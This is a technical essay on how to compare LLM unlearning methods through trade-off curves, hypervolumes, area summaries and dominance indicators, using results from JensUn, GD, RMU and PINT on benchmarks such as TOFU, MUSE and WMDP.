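A higher retain weight does not always mean less forgetting. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a full sweep in which GD left 68%, 0%, 4% and 60% of the targeted knowledge in the model at retain weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The run at 0.5 also had lower retain accuracy than the run at 5 (46.8% against 47.4%), so it was worse on both axes. A curve joining the points in order of retain weight would double back.

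### JensUn's sweep of the retain weight

JensUn trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to reproduce the original model's predictions on the retain set. It measures the error in both with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are two probability distributions over the next word, and KL is the KL divergence. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this measure is bounded, so it cannot grow without limit during a long run.

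Using the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence also makes the first training steps gentler. Let q be the probability the model gives to the desired word of the refusal. Singh and colleagues show that the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is 2(1 − q) for the KL divergence and q(1 − q) · ln((1 + q)/q) for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. At q = 0.01, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. The retain term has no gradient at the start because the model has not yet changed, so a large forget gradient could do damage before the retain term counteracts it.

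Singh and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 forget-set questions about five historical events, including the Challenger disaster and the Cod Wars. They asked each question in many versions and counted it as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. For the sweep, they varied the retain weight λ and kept the learning rate and forget weight fixed.

One measure of utility is the win rate, for which a language model compares the unlearned model's replies to 100 general instructions with the original model's. Wins count as 1 and ties as ½, so a model as good as the original scores 0.50. Another measure, shown in the last column below, is accuracy on 400 retain questions that were also used in training.

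| Method | λ | Forget-set accuracy (%) | Win rate | MMLU (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 76 | 0.50 | 59.6 | 52.6 |
| JensUn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.48 | 58.6 | 49.2 |
| JensUn | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 58.2 | 49.1 |
| JensUn | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 59.5 | 48.8 |
| JensUn | 3 | 38 | 0.52 | 59.8 | 49.3 |
| JensUn | 5 | 48 | 0.52 | 59.8 | 50.3 |
| GD | 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 58.4 | 58.9 |
| GD | 0.6 | 5 | 0.23 | 57.4 | 69.5 |
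| GD | 0.7 | 4 | 0.26 | 59.5 | 70.6 |
| GD | 0.8 | 8 | 0.31 | 59.6 | 78.0 |
| GD | 0.95 | 16 | 0.29 | 60.3 | 79.9 |
| GD | 0.98 | 67 | 0.18 | 60.1 | 84.4 |

Applying the four steps to these runs gives the following curves. Each entry is the highest utility among the runs that meet the limit on forget-set accuracy.

| Forget-set accuracy at most | JensUn win rate | GD win rate | JensUn MMLU (%) | GD MMLU (%) |
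|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.48 | 0.21 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| 8% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 59.5 | 59.6 |
| 16% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.31 | 59.8 | 60.3 |

Singh and colleagues say that JensUn "consistently lies on the Pareto front". This is true for the win rate if it means that no other method's run dominates any JensUn run. On MMLU, the curves cross, and GD's run at λ = 0.95 dominates JensUn's runs at λ = 3 and λ = 5. The MMLU Pareto front consists of two JensUn runs and two GD runs. On their measure of repetitive wording, an RMU run also narrowly dominates JensUn's run at λ = 3.

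The win rate deserves more weight here. MMLU only requires choosing among four options, so a model that can no longer write properly may still score well. The GD models, for example, often repeated single words, which the win rate detects but MMLU does not. Singh and colleagues include MMLU mainly for comparison with earlier work and advise against relying on it.

Retain accuracy gives the opposite ranking, with GD far ahead at every level of forgetting. But GD trains on the correct answers to the questions used to measure retain accuracy, while JensUn only tries to preserve the original model's answers. With λ = 0.5, GD scored 112% of the original model's accuracy on these training questions but only 81% on 100 new questions about related events. JensUn with λ = 0.5 scored 94% on the training questions and 84% on the new ones. The gap on the new questions is too small to rank the two methods,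 but GD's large lead is gone, so a curve based on the training questions would have misled readers.

RMU's part of the sweep is also uninformative, because its forget-set accuracy stayed between 18% and 25% across five retain weights. Its accuracy ranged from 12% to 35% in a separate search over learning rates, so the retain weight was the wrong setting to vary for RMU.

A second experiment shows that a table with one model per method can leave out important information. Singh and colleagues removed facts about ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini. In the main table, JensUn dominates GD because its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions is lower for the forget set (16.3% versus 22.3%) and higher for the retain set (40.8% versus 36.4%).

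The appendix lists runs with higher learning rates, in which GD reached 5.3% and 31.0%, and JensUn reached 7.8% and 29.2%. GD dominates JensUn at this stronger level of forgetting, so the two curves cross. JensUn stays ahead on ordinary questions throughout.

### What two curves can settle

If method A's curve is never below method B's and is sometimes above it, A is at least as good at every tolerance and better at some. If the curves cross, each method is better at some tolerances, so which one a reader should choose depends on their tolerance.

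Comparing trade-off curves also settles much of the argument about composite scores. If method A's curve is nowhere below method B's, then for every run of B, A has a run with at least as much forgetting and at least as much utility. Any composite that never falls when either score rises, such as the harmonic mean or the product, must therefore give A's best run a score at least as high as B's best, however it weighs forgetting against utility.

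The conclusion applies only to the range tested and to the measures on the axes. It also assumes that more forgetting is always better, unless the forgetting axis uses a score that peaks at the retrained model's level.

Curves also help test changes to a method. A new component may increase forgetting and lower utility only because it makes unlearning stronger, and a smaller retain weight might have had the same effect. The component improves the trade-off only if it moves the curve outward. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) adds components to its method one by one and plots a separate curve for each version.

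### Joining points with straight lines

Plots often connect neighbouring points with straight lines, which suggests results that nobody has measured. JensUn's forget-set accuracy jumps from 2% to 38% between λ = 2 and λ = 3. A straight line would put the win rate at 0.51 for an accuracy of 20%, but a run with λ = 2.5 could fall above or below the line. The staircase gives 0.50 at that level, a win rate that an existing model reached.

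Mixing the weights of two models, as in Unlearning with Control, produces a real model, but its scores don't necessarily lie on the straight line between the scores of the original two.

If two models are served at random, their average accuracy falls on the straight line between their points on the trade-off plot. Suppose one model answers 80% of the forget-set questions correctly and the other answers none correctly. If each request is equally likely to go to either model, an average of 40% of the answers in a single round of questions will be correct.

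But a user can ask the same question more than once. After k attempts at each question, the expected share of recovered facts is 80% × (1 − ½ᵏ), or 77.5% after five attempts. A persistent user can therefore recover nearly all of the knowledge, even though the midpoint of the line indicates that half of it is gone.

The test used by Singh and colleagues would expose this mixture. They count a fact as remembered if any version of the question gets a correct answer, so, as they point out, adding versions can never lower the measured accuracy. With 30 versions per question, the chance that all of them go to the model that has forgotten is about one in a billion, so the mixture would score about 80%, as badly as the model that remembers.

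Assigning each user permanently to one model would stop repeated attempts from a single account, but half of the users would still have access to the facts, and anyone could open a second account. Someone with a right to erasure would be unlikely to accept that the company had deleted their data for only half of its customers.

The line is more reasonable when harm depends on how often a model produces unwanted output. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) includes a task in which code models unlearn outdated functions. Using the old model for half of the requests instead of all of them would roughly halve the number of outdated suggestions. The average is the relevant measure here because repeated requests don't reveal a secret.

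A straight line between two models has even less meaning when one axis is TOFU's p-value. The midpoint between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴ is 10⁻⁸ on a logarithmic axis and about 5 × 10⁻⁵ on a linear one, and neither is the p-value of a mixture of the two models.

### More runs flatter a curve

Curves are built from the best runs, and some runs look good by luck. Suppose all runs of a method have the same true utility, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the best of 5 runs would look about 0.035 better than the mean, and the best of 27 about 0.06 better. Two equally good methods would then seem to differ by about 0.025 if one had 5 runs and the other had 27.

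In a real sweep, the runs differ in unlearning strength, so there are fewer to choose from at each level and the effect is usually smaller. More runs can also find settings that really are better, but the curve alone doesn't distinguish this gain from luck.

Errors of this size are realistic. Singh and colleagues measured the same models' win rates on two sets of instructions, and NPO scored 0.27 on the set of 300 and 0.20 on the set of 100. Ji and colleagues repeated existing methods on TOFU and got some results that were lower than the original paper's, which they attribute to random seeds.

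Liu and colleagues report results for the same combination of model, dataset and algorithm in two tables. Selecting the forget examples from the labelled target data gives a retain score of 0.207 in the first table and 0.147 in the second. Compared with RASLIK, this selection method forgets less and retains more in the first table, but forgets more and retains less in the second. If both tables used the same settings, chance alone can change where a method falls on the frontier.

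JensUn's lead over GD in win rate is too large to be explained by such errors. With 100 instructions, the standard error is at most about 0.05 per model, while the gap is 0.27 at complete forgetting and 0.19 at a forget-set accuracy of 8%. JensUn also didn't have more chances to score well, since the sweep included five JensUn runs and six GD runs. The differences among JensUn's win rates, which range from 0.48 to 0.52, may well be noise.

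Averaging runs with different random seeds reduces noise. The source-code paper trains each method five times with its chosen settings and averages the results. Averaging five seeds for each of 27 settings would reduce independent errors of 0.03 to about 0.013, and the best setting would then look about 0.027 better than it is, but this would take 135 training runs. It takes less compute to repeat only the runs on the curve and report the new results without the old ones, which are on the curve partly because of luck.

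Retesting the chosen configurations on new questions removes the luck that comes from the choice of questions. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) uses a small version of MMLU, among other tests, to find the best three configurations, then tests those three on the full version and reports their average. It does not retest forgetting in a similar way, so the forgetting score may still be too optimistic.

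Equal tuning budgets also help. *Learning What to Forget* gives each method 50 trials in its main search on TOFU, starting with the settings its original paper recommends. Even then, 50 trials search two hyperparameters more thoroughly than they search five. If the budgets are unequal, one can repeatedly draw random subsets from the larger search, each the size of the smaller search, and average the resulting curves.

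It also helps to show every run. Koh and colleagues plot the trade-off on TOFU and mark each method's best configuration with a larger symbol. A chosen run's result is more credible if runs with similar settings have similar scores.

### More axes, higher costs and no single winner

One model dominates another less often as more axes are added. If ten models had independent random scores, about 2.9 would be undominated on two axes, 5.1 on three and 6.9 on four. Forgetting and utility usually trade off against each other, which leaves even more models undominated.

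In the main comparison by Singh and colleagues, adding metrics also leaves more methods undominated. On forget-set accuracy and win rate alone, JensUn dominates the other seven methods. When accuracy on new retain questions is added, RMU is also undominated. Adding MMLU as well makes direct preference optimisation and a variant of JensUn that uses the KL divergence undominated, for a total of four of the eight methods.

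Researchers can limit this by choosing the axes before they see the results and leaving out measures they don't trust. They can also turn some axes into thresholds, for example by excluding every model with a win rate below 0.40, and draw curves for the remaining axes. This brings back the arbitrariness of thresholds, but on fewer axes.

A more practical objection is the computing time required. One JensUn run took about 15 minutes on two A100 GPUs, or half a GPU-hour. At that rate, training for the 22 published runs of the retain-weight sweep would take about 11 GPU-hours. Singh and colleagues report that their main experiments on historical facts took 70 to 90 GPU-hours in total, including all tuning. That is manageable for a model with 3 billion parameters, but the computing time rises steeply with model size.

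Evaluation can also be expensive. In *Learning What to Forget*, one final evaluation pass cost about $180 in fees for the language model that judged the answers. The paper therefore tuned its methods with a cheap score, the difference in extraction strength between the retain set and the forget set. It ran the 50 trials on a model with 1 billion parameters and later tried only five learning rates per method, with the other settings fixed. However, a cheap score may discard runs that the full evaluation would have placed on the curve.

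Trade-off curves show which method is better overall unless they cross. If they do, a developer with a fixed requirement can still compare the methods at that level and check whether the gap between them is larger than the noise.

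## Areas and other one-number summaries of a curve

Researchers comparing several methods on many benchmarks may want to summarize each trade-off curve with one number, usually the area under it. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) gives the intuitive reason for using areas to compare classifiers: if one curve lies strictly above another, it is better at every setting and also has more area under it. When two unlearning curves cross, neither method is better at every level of forgetting, and which curve has the larger area can depend on where the axes start and how they are scaled.

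### Hypervolume and its reference point

The hypervolume of a set of operating points is the size of the region that they dominate, measured from a reference point. With two axes this is an area, and with three it is a volume. The reference point (f₀, u₀) marks the values at which forgetting and utility start to count. If the undominated points run from the least forgetting, f₁, to the most, fₙ, then

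hypervolume = (f₁ − f₀)(u₁ − u₀) + (f₂ − f₁)(u₂ − u₀) + … + (fₙ − fₙ₋₁)(uₙ − u₀)

Each term is the area of a rectangle under one step of the staircase curve. With the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume is the area under the staircase. A single model gives a single rectangle, as in the product score of Atil and colleagues. The untouched model, at (0, 1), adds no area because its rectangle has no width.

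The hypothetical methods A and B from the discussion of thresholds show how much the reference point matters. A's models have forgetting scores of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 at utilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80. B's have 0.20, 0.55 and 0.90 at the same utilities. Measured from a utility of 0, the areas are

A: 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.652

B: 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.791

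B wins comfortably. But suppose nobody would deploy a model that had lost more than a quarter of its utility, so the researcher measures from 0.75 instead:

A: 0.40 × 0.23 + 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.127

B: 0.20 × 0.23 + 0.35 × 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.116

A now has the larger area, although the models haven't changed. B's advantage comes from forgetting levels between 0.70 and 0.90, which A can't reach. That part of B's area is 0.80 high when measured from a utility of 0, but only 0.05 high when measured from 0.75. A's area exceeds B's when the reference utility is above 0.695.

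Subtracting chance accuracy from utility moves the reference point in the same way. A paper that reports hypervolumes therefore needs to state where both axes start, or readers can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have reversed the ranking.

### The weights inside an area

The area under a trade-off curve is also an average. Suppose the level of forgetting φ that a developer requires is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best available utility is U(φ), or 0 if no model forgets enough. Its average is

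area = ∫₀¹ U(φ) dφ

A's area of 0.652 is thus its average utility over all these requirements, including the 30% that it can't meet.

The same area is the average of F(τ), the best forgetting score at a utility threshold τ, when τ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Four fifths of the weight then goes to thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where B always scores better. The choice of reference utility determines which thresholds the average includes. Measuring from 0.75 restricts it to thresholds between 0.75 and 1, and dividing the two smaller areas by 0.25 gives average forgetting scores of 0.508 for A and 0.464 for B.

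Different ranges of required forgetting favour different methods too. If the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.60, A's average utility is 0.953 and B's is 0.918. If the range is 0.50 to 1 instead, A's average is 0.34 and B's is 0.65. A developer who has to remove hazardous knowledge has little use for a method's results at 10% forgetting, but a plain area gives those results as much weight as the ones at 90%. A researcher who knows which levels matter can average U(φ) using a stated weight function w(φ) that emphasises them.

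Stretching an axis unevenly also changes the weights. Squaring every forgetting score doesn't change which method wins at each utility threshold, but in the example measured from 0.75, it puts B ahead by 0.074 to 0.073. The choice of axis matters especially for TOFU's forget quality, because p-values above 0.1 fill 90% of a linear axis but may fill only a small part of a logarithmic one.

How the points are joined can also change which method wins. With straight lines instead of steps, B again wins when the area is measured from 0.75, by 0.148 to 0.140, because its points are further apart and the lines add more area between them. The area under a staircase also favours methods that were given more runs, because an extra run can never reduce it.

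### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

Statisticians have argued about similar hidden weights in the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A fraud classifier, for example, may score each payment and flag those above a threshold. Moving the threshold changes both the share of frauds it catches and the share of honest payments it wrongly flags (the false-alarm rate). The ROC curve plots the first share against the second, and the AUC is the average share of frauds caught, with every false-alarm rate weighted equally.

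Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, warns that the AUC can mislead when curves cross. One classifier may have the larger area while another does better over almost the whole range that users need. Crossing is common, partly because researchers often compare classifiers of similar quality. Hand cites a study of ten datasets, only one of which had a classifier that was best throughout.

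Hand's main objection is that the AUC compares two classifiers as if the same mistakes had different costs, although the costs depend on the problem and not on the classifier. If a bank knows how serious a missed fraud is relative to a false alarm, it can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. Hand shows that the AUC amounts to averaging this lowest cost over many possible cost ratios, with weights that depend on the classifier's own scores. He proposes the H measure, which uses one fixed distribution of costs for every classifier.

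Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They instead pick a case at random, use its score as the threshold, and draw the relative importance of the two errors separately and uniformly. The expected loss is then

(1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

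Neither choice depends on the classifier, so the AUC has a consistent meaning. But a classifier that ranks every case correctly still has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad. Flach and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume random thresholds than perfect ones. In unlearning, a developer can measure several models before releasing one, so it seems more reasonable to assume that the developer chooses sensibly.

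Hand's objection doesn't apply to a developer with a fixed forgetting requirement, because the area gives each requirement the same weight for every method, provided that the axes are the same. It does apply to a developer with a fixed exchange rate between forgetting and utility, because the area weights exchange rates differently for different methods. On a smooth curve, this developer would choose the point where utility falls at exactly that rate. For the curves U = 1 − φ² and U = 1 − φ⁴, the point at φ is the best choice when the exchange rate is 2φ and 4φ³ respectively. At φ = 0.5 these rates are 1 and 0.5, so half of the first curve's weight goes to exchange rates below 1 and half of the second's to rates below 0.5.

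### PINT's areas on eight benchmarks

*Forget What Comes Next* uses areas to compare its method, PINT, with gradient ascent (GA), GD, NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU. A language model turns the text so far into an internal representation, from which it predicts the next word. PINT trains the model so that these representations carry as little information as possible about the next words of the text to be forgotten. It also keeps the representations of retained text close to the original model's.

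The comparison covers eight settings, counting TOFU's three splits separately:

| Setting | Model | Remaining knowledge | Utility | Target for forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1%, 5% and 10% splits | Llama-3.2-1B | Word overlap with the forgotten answers | TOFU's nine-part model utility | Retrained model |
| MUSE, news articles | Llama-2-7B | Word overlap on questions about the forgotten articles | The same for retained articles | Retrained model |
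| MUSE, four Harry Potter books | ICLM-7B | Word overlap on questions about the forgotten books | The same for retained texts | Retrained model |
| WMDP, biology and cybersecurity | Zephyr-7B | Accuracy on hazardous questions | MMLU accuracy | 25%, the level of guessing |
| Gaussian poisons | OLMo 2, 2.7B | How well a test detects the poisons | Ability to predict clean text | 0, undetectable |

The Gaussian poisons are random noise that researchers added to some training sequences. Training on them leaves a trace in the model's gradients, which a statistical test can detect. Detectability is 2 × AUC − 1, so it is 0 when the test does no better than chance. Because the noise is unrelated to the text, the model can't produce the trace by guessing well, and the test doesn't need a retrained model for comparison.

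To put the settings on a common scale, the paper converts the measure of remaining knowledge, m, into a forgetting score:

forgetting = (m(original) − m(unlearned)) / (m(original) − m(target)), with a cap at 1

Utility is the unlearned model's utility divided by the original model's, also capped at 1. On WMDP, the paper first subtracts 25 percentage points from both models' MMLU accuracies. The hypothetical WMDP model from earlier, with a forgetting score of 0.75 and a retained utility of 0.91, would by itself have an area of 0.69. A method has an area of 0 if it doesn't forget at all and 1 if it reaches the forgetting target without losing utility.

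The cap on forgetting hides over-forgetting, as the capped scores discussed earlier do. The cap on utility limits the scores of NPO and UNDIAL, which exceed the original model's on TOFU because both methods train on retain-set answers that the utility test also uses. It removes only the gain above 100%, so a model that lost 10% of its utility elsewhere and regained 8% this way would still get credit for the 8%.

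PINT's mean area is 0.95, and no other method's mean is above 0.90. Each mean averages six values, because TOFU's three splits are counted as one benchmark. PINT has the largest area, or an area within 1% of the largest, in six of the eight settings. An appendix gives the area for each method and benchmark.

The gap is largest on the Gaussian poisons. PINT makes them undetectable while keeping 91% of the original utility, and the best competing method keeps 63%. A lead of 0.05 in the mean of six values is a total lead of about 0.30, so a large gap on one benchmark could account for much of it.

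An area of 0.95 is also compatible with very different utilities at the same level of forgetting. A method could keep 95% of its utility all the way to the target, or keep 100% until it was 95% of the way there and then lose all of it. A single curve with area S guarantees a utility of only (S − φ)/(1 − φ) at a forgetting level φ below S. For S = 0.95, this is 0.90 halfway to the target and 0.50 at nine tenths of the way. There is no guarantee at the target, so a developer who has to reach it should look at the utility there instead.

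The results also depend on how forgetting is measured. On the news articles, every method loses at least a third of its utility before it answers questions as poorly as the retrained model. If forgetting is instead measured by how much of the articles a model reproduces word for word, PINT keeps 91% of its utility when it reaches the retrained model's level, GA keeps 83% and RMU keeps 68%.

A separate test, not included in the mean area, shows that broad utility measures can miss damage to closely related knowledge. Models learned the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people and then had to forget the occupations of 256 of them. RMU and PINT both lowered accuracy on occupations to near chance, but RMU also reduced accuracy on majors from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

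### Why the paper avoids single checkpoints

*Forget What Comes Next* compares whole curves because a single checkpoint shows only one point of a method's trade-off. It also cites warnings from Wang and colleagues about sensitivity to settings and from Dorna and colleagues about selection rules.

These are good reasons to publish curves, but they don't justify using the plain area in particular as a summary. An average is still a choice of formula, just as a selection rule is. Someone who cares mainly about the last tenth of the way to the target might rank the methods differently from the same curves.

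The search was thorough, covering about 2,400 settings in roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. The paper extended each method's range of settings until its runs ranged from barely changing the model to reaching the target, and added intermediate values where results changed sharply. This makes it less likely that a method lost because of a badly chosen grid. However, it also gives some methods more chances of a lucky result than others, and all methods within a benchmark used the same random seed. On the Gaussian poisons, every method had nine runs, each measured every 25 training steps.

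### Rescaling from best to worst

The first figure in *Forget What Comes Next* doesn't show the plain areas. On each benchmark, it gives the best method 1, the worst 0 and the others values in between:

rescaled area = (area − worst area) / (best area − worst area)

The paper rescales the areas to make the differences between methods visible on every benchmark, so a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst method looks as wide as a gap of 0.60. The reported means of 0.95 and at most 0.90 use the original areas, but the appendix also averages the rescaled ones.

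A method's average rescaled area can depend on which other methods are in the comparison, even ones that nobody would choose. Suppose method X has areas of 0.90 and 0.60 on two benchmarks, and method Y has 0.80 and 0.68. Their means before rescaling are 0.75 and 0.74. The next table shows their rescaled areas with and without a third method.

| Third method's areas | X rescaled | X's mean | Y rescaled | Y's mean |
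|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 0.55 | 1 and 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.89 and 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 and 0 | 1 and 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.67 |

Both versions of the third method are worse than X and Y on both benchmarks. Yet adding one version makes Y win easily, and adding the other makes X win by a similar margin. A very low score on one benchmark stretches its scale, so the difference between X and Y there almost disappears and their difference on the other benchmark decides the result.

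Weak baselines such as GA can therefore change the ranking of the leading methods. Fixed end points, such as the untouched model and the target, avoid this problem, and the plain areas already use them.

### What a larger area proves

If A's curve is never below B's and is above it somewhere within the measured region, A has the larger hypervolume. If A is better only below the reference utility or beyond a cap, the two hypervolumes can be equal.

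So if A has the larger area, B's curve can't dominate A's, but A's need not dominate B's, because the two may cross. In *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) studied measures of this kind for algorithms that search for good trade-offs between several goals. Hypervolume was the only one they knew of that always gives a higher value to one set than another when the first is better.

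Areas alone can't show whether one curve dominates another, even when each curve is a single model. A model at (0.80, 0.50) has an area of 0.40, while models at (0.70, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.70) both have an area of 0.35. The model at (0.80, 0.50) dominates the one at (0.70, 0.50) but not the one at (0.50, 0.70), even though those two have the same area.

Adding more numbers, such as the length of the curve or the spacing of its points, doesn't solve the problem in general. Zitzler and colleagues prove that no finite list of numbers, each computed from one set of points at a time, can always show whether one set is better than another. "Better" here means that every point in the other set is matched or beaten, and that the two sets differ. The proof goes roughly as follows:

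1. Draw a straight line that slopes downwards on the plot of forgetting against utility. No point on it dominates another, so any selection of its points is a possible frontier.
2. There are more such selections than there are real numbers. A finite list of real numbers has only as many possible values as there are real numbers, so two different frontiers, P and Q, must have the same list.
3. One of them, say P, contains a point z that Q lacks. If P also has other points, it is better than a frontier with z alone. Q is not, because none of its points matches or beats z.
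4. A rule based only on the lists must give P and Q the same verdict against z, so one of the verdicts is wrong. A similar argument covers frontiers with a single point.

The proof relies on frontiers of unlimited size, whereas a real sweep has perhaps 27 runs. Zitzler and colleagues show that one number can be enough for sets with a fixed maximum size. They interleave the digits of all the scores into one long decimal, from which a program could recover every point and check for dominance. But this number wouldn't show how much better one method was, so it would be useless as a summary.

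A second theorem is more relevant to ordinary comparisons. Suppose one model is at least as good as another on every axis exactly when it does at least as well on every number in a list of summary scores. The list must then have at least as many numbers as there are axes. So even with one model per method, combining forgetting and utility into a single number loses information about which models dominate others.

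### Comparing two curves directly

Numbers computed from two curves together don't have this limitation. One option is to split the difference in area into the part that only A dominates and the part that only B dominates. In the example of A and B, these parts are:

| Reference utility | Only A dominates | Only B dominates | B's area minus A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| 0.75 | 0.021 | 0.010 | −0.011 |

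Both parts are above zero in each row, so the curves cross. If only A's part were above zero, A would be better throughout the measured region. The winner changed because moving the reference point removed most of B's part and none of A's.

Another option is the smallest amount that must be added to both scores of every model in A for A to match or beat every point in B. Zitzler and colleagues call this an ε-indicator. Here the amount for A is 0.20, because A's highest forgetting score is 0.70 and B's is 0.90 at the same utility. The amount for B is only 0.08, which it needs to match A's utility of 0.98 at a forgetting score of 0.40. A is better than B exactly when A needs no increase and B does. The ε-indicator needs no reference point, but it still depends on how the axes are scaled.

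Zitzler and colleagues recommend the ε-indicator for general statements about which set is better. They also discuss coverage, which is the share of one set's points that the other set matches or beats. Here, A covers two of B's three points, and B covers one of A's. These shares show that the curves cross but not how large the differences are, and they can change if extra runs land close to an existing point.

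Comparing methods directly produces many more numbers than reporting an area for each. Seven methods have seven areas but 42 ordered pairs, or 336 pairs over eight benchmarks. A paper could report areas for all methods and direct comparisons only for the leading few.

None of these measures removes chance differences between training runs. Zitzler and colleagues assume one run of each algorithm. *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) defines typical performance by analogy with the median and uses statistical tests that don't assume a particular distribution. For unlearning, one could repeat a sweep with several random seeds and take the median of the best utilities at each level of forgetting. Repeating the whole search in *Forget What Comes Next* five times would take about 10,000 GPU-hours. Repeating only the TOFU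 part would be much easier, because training and evaluating one model there took less than six minutes on average for each method.
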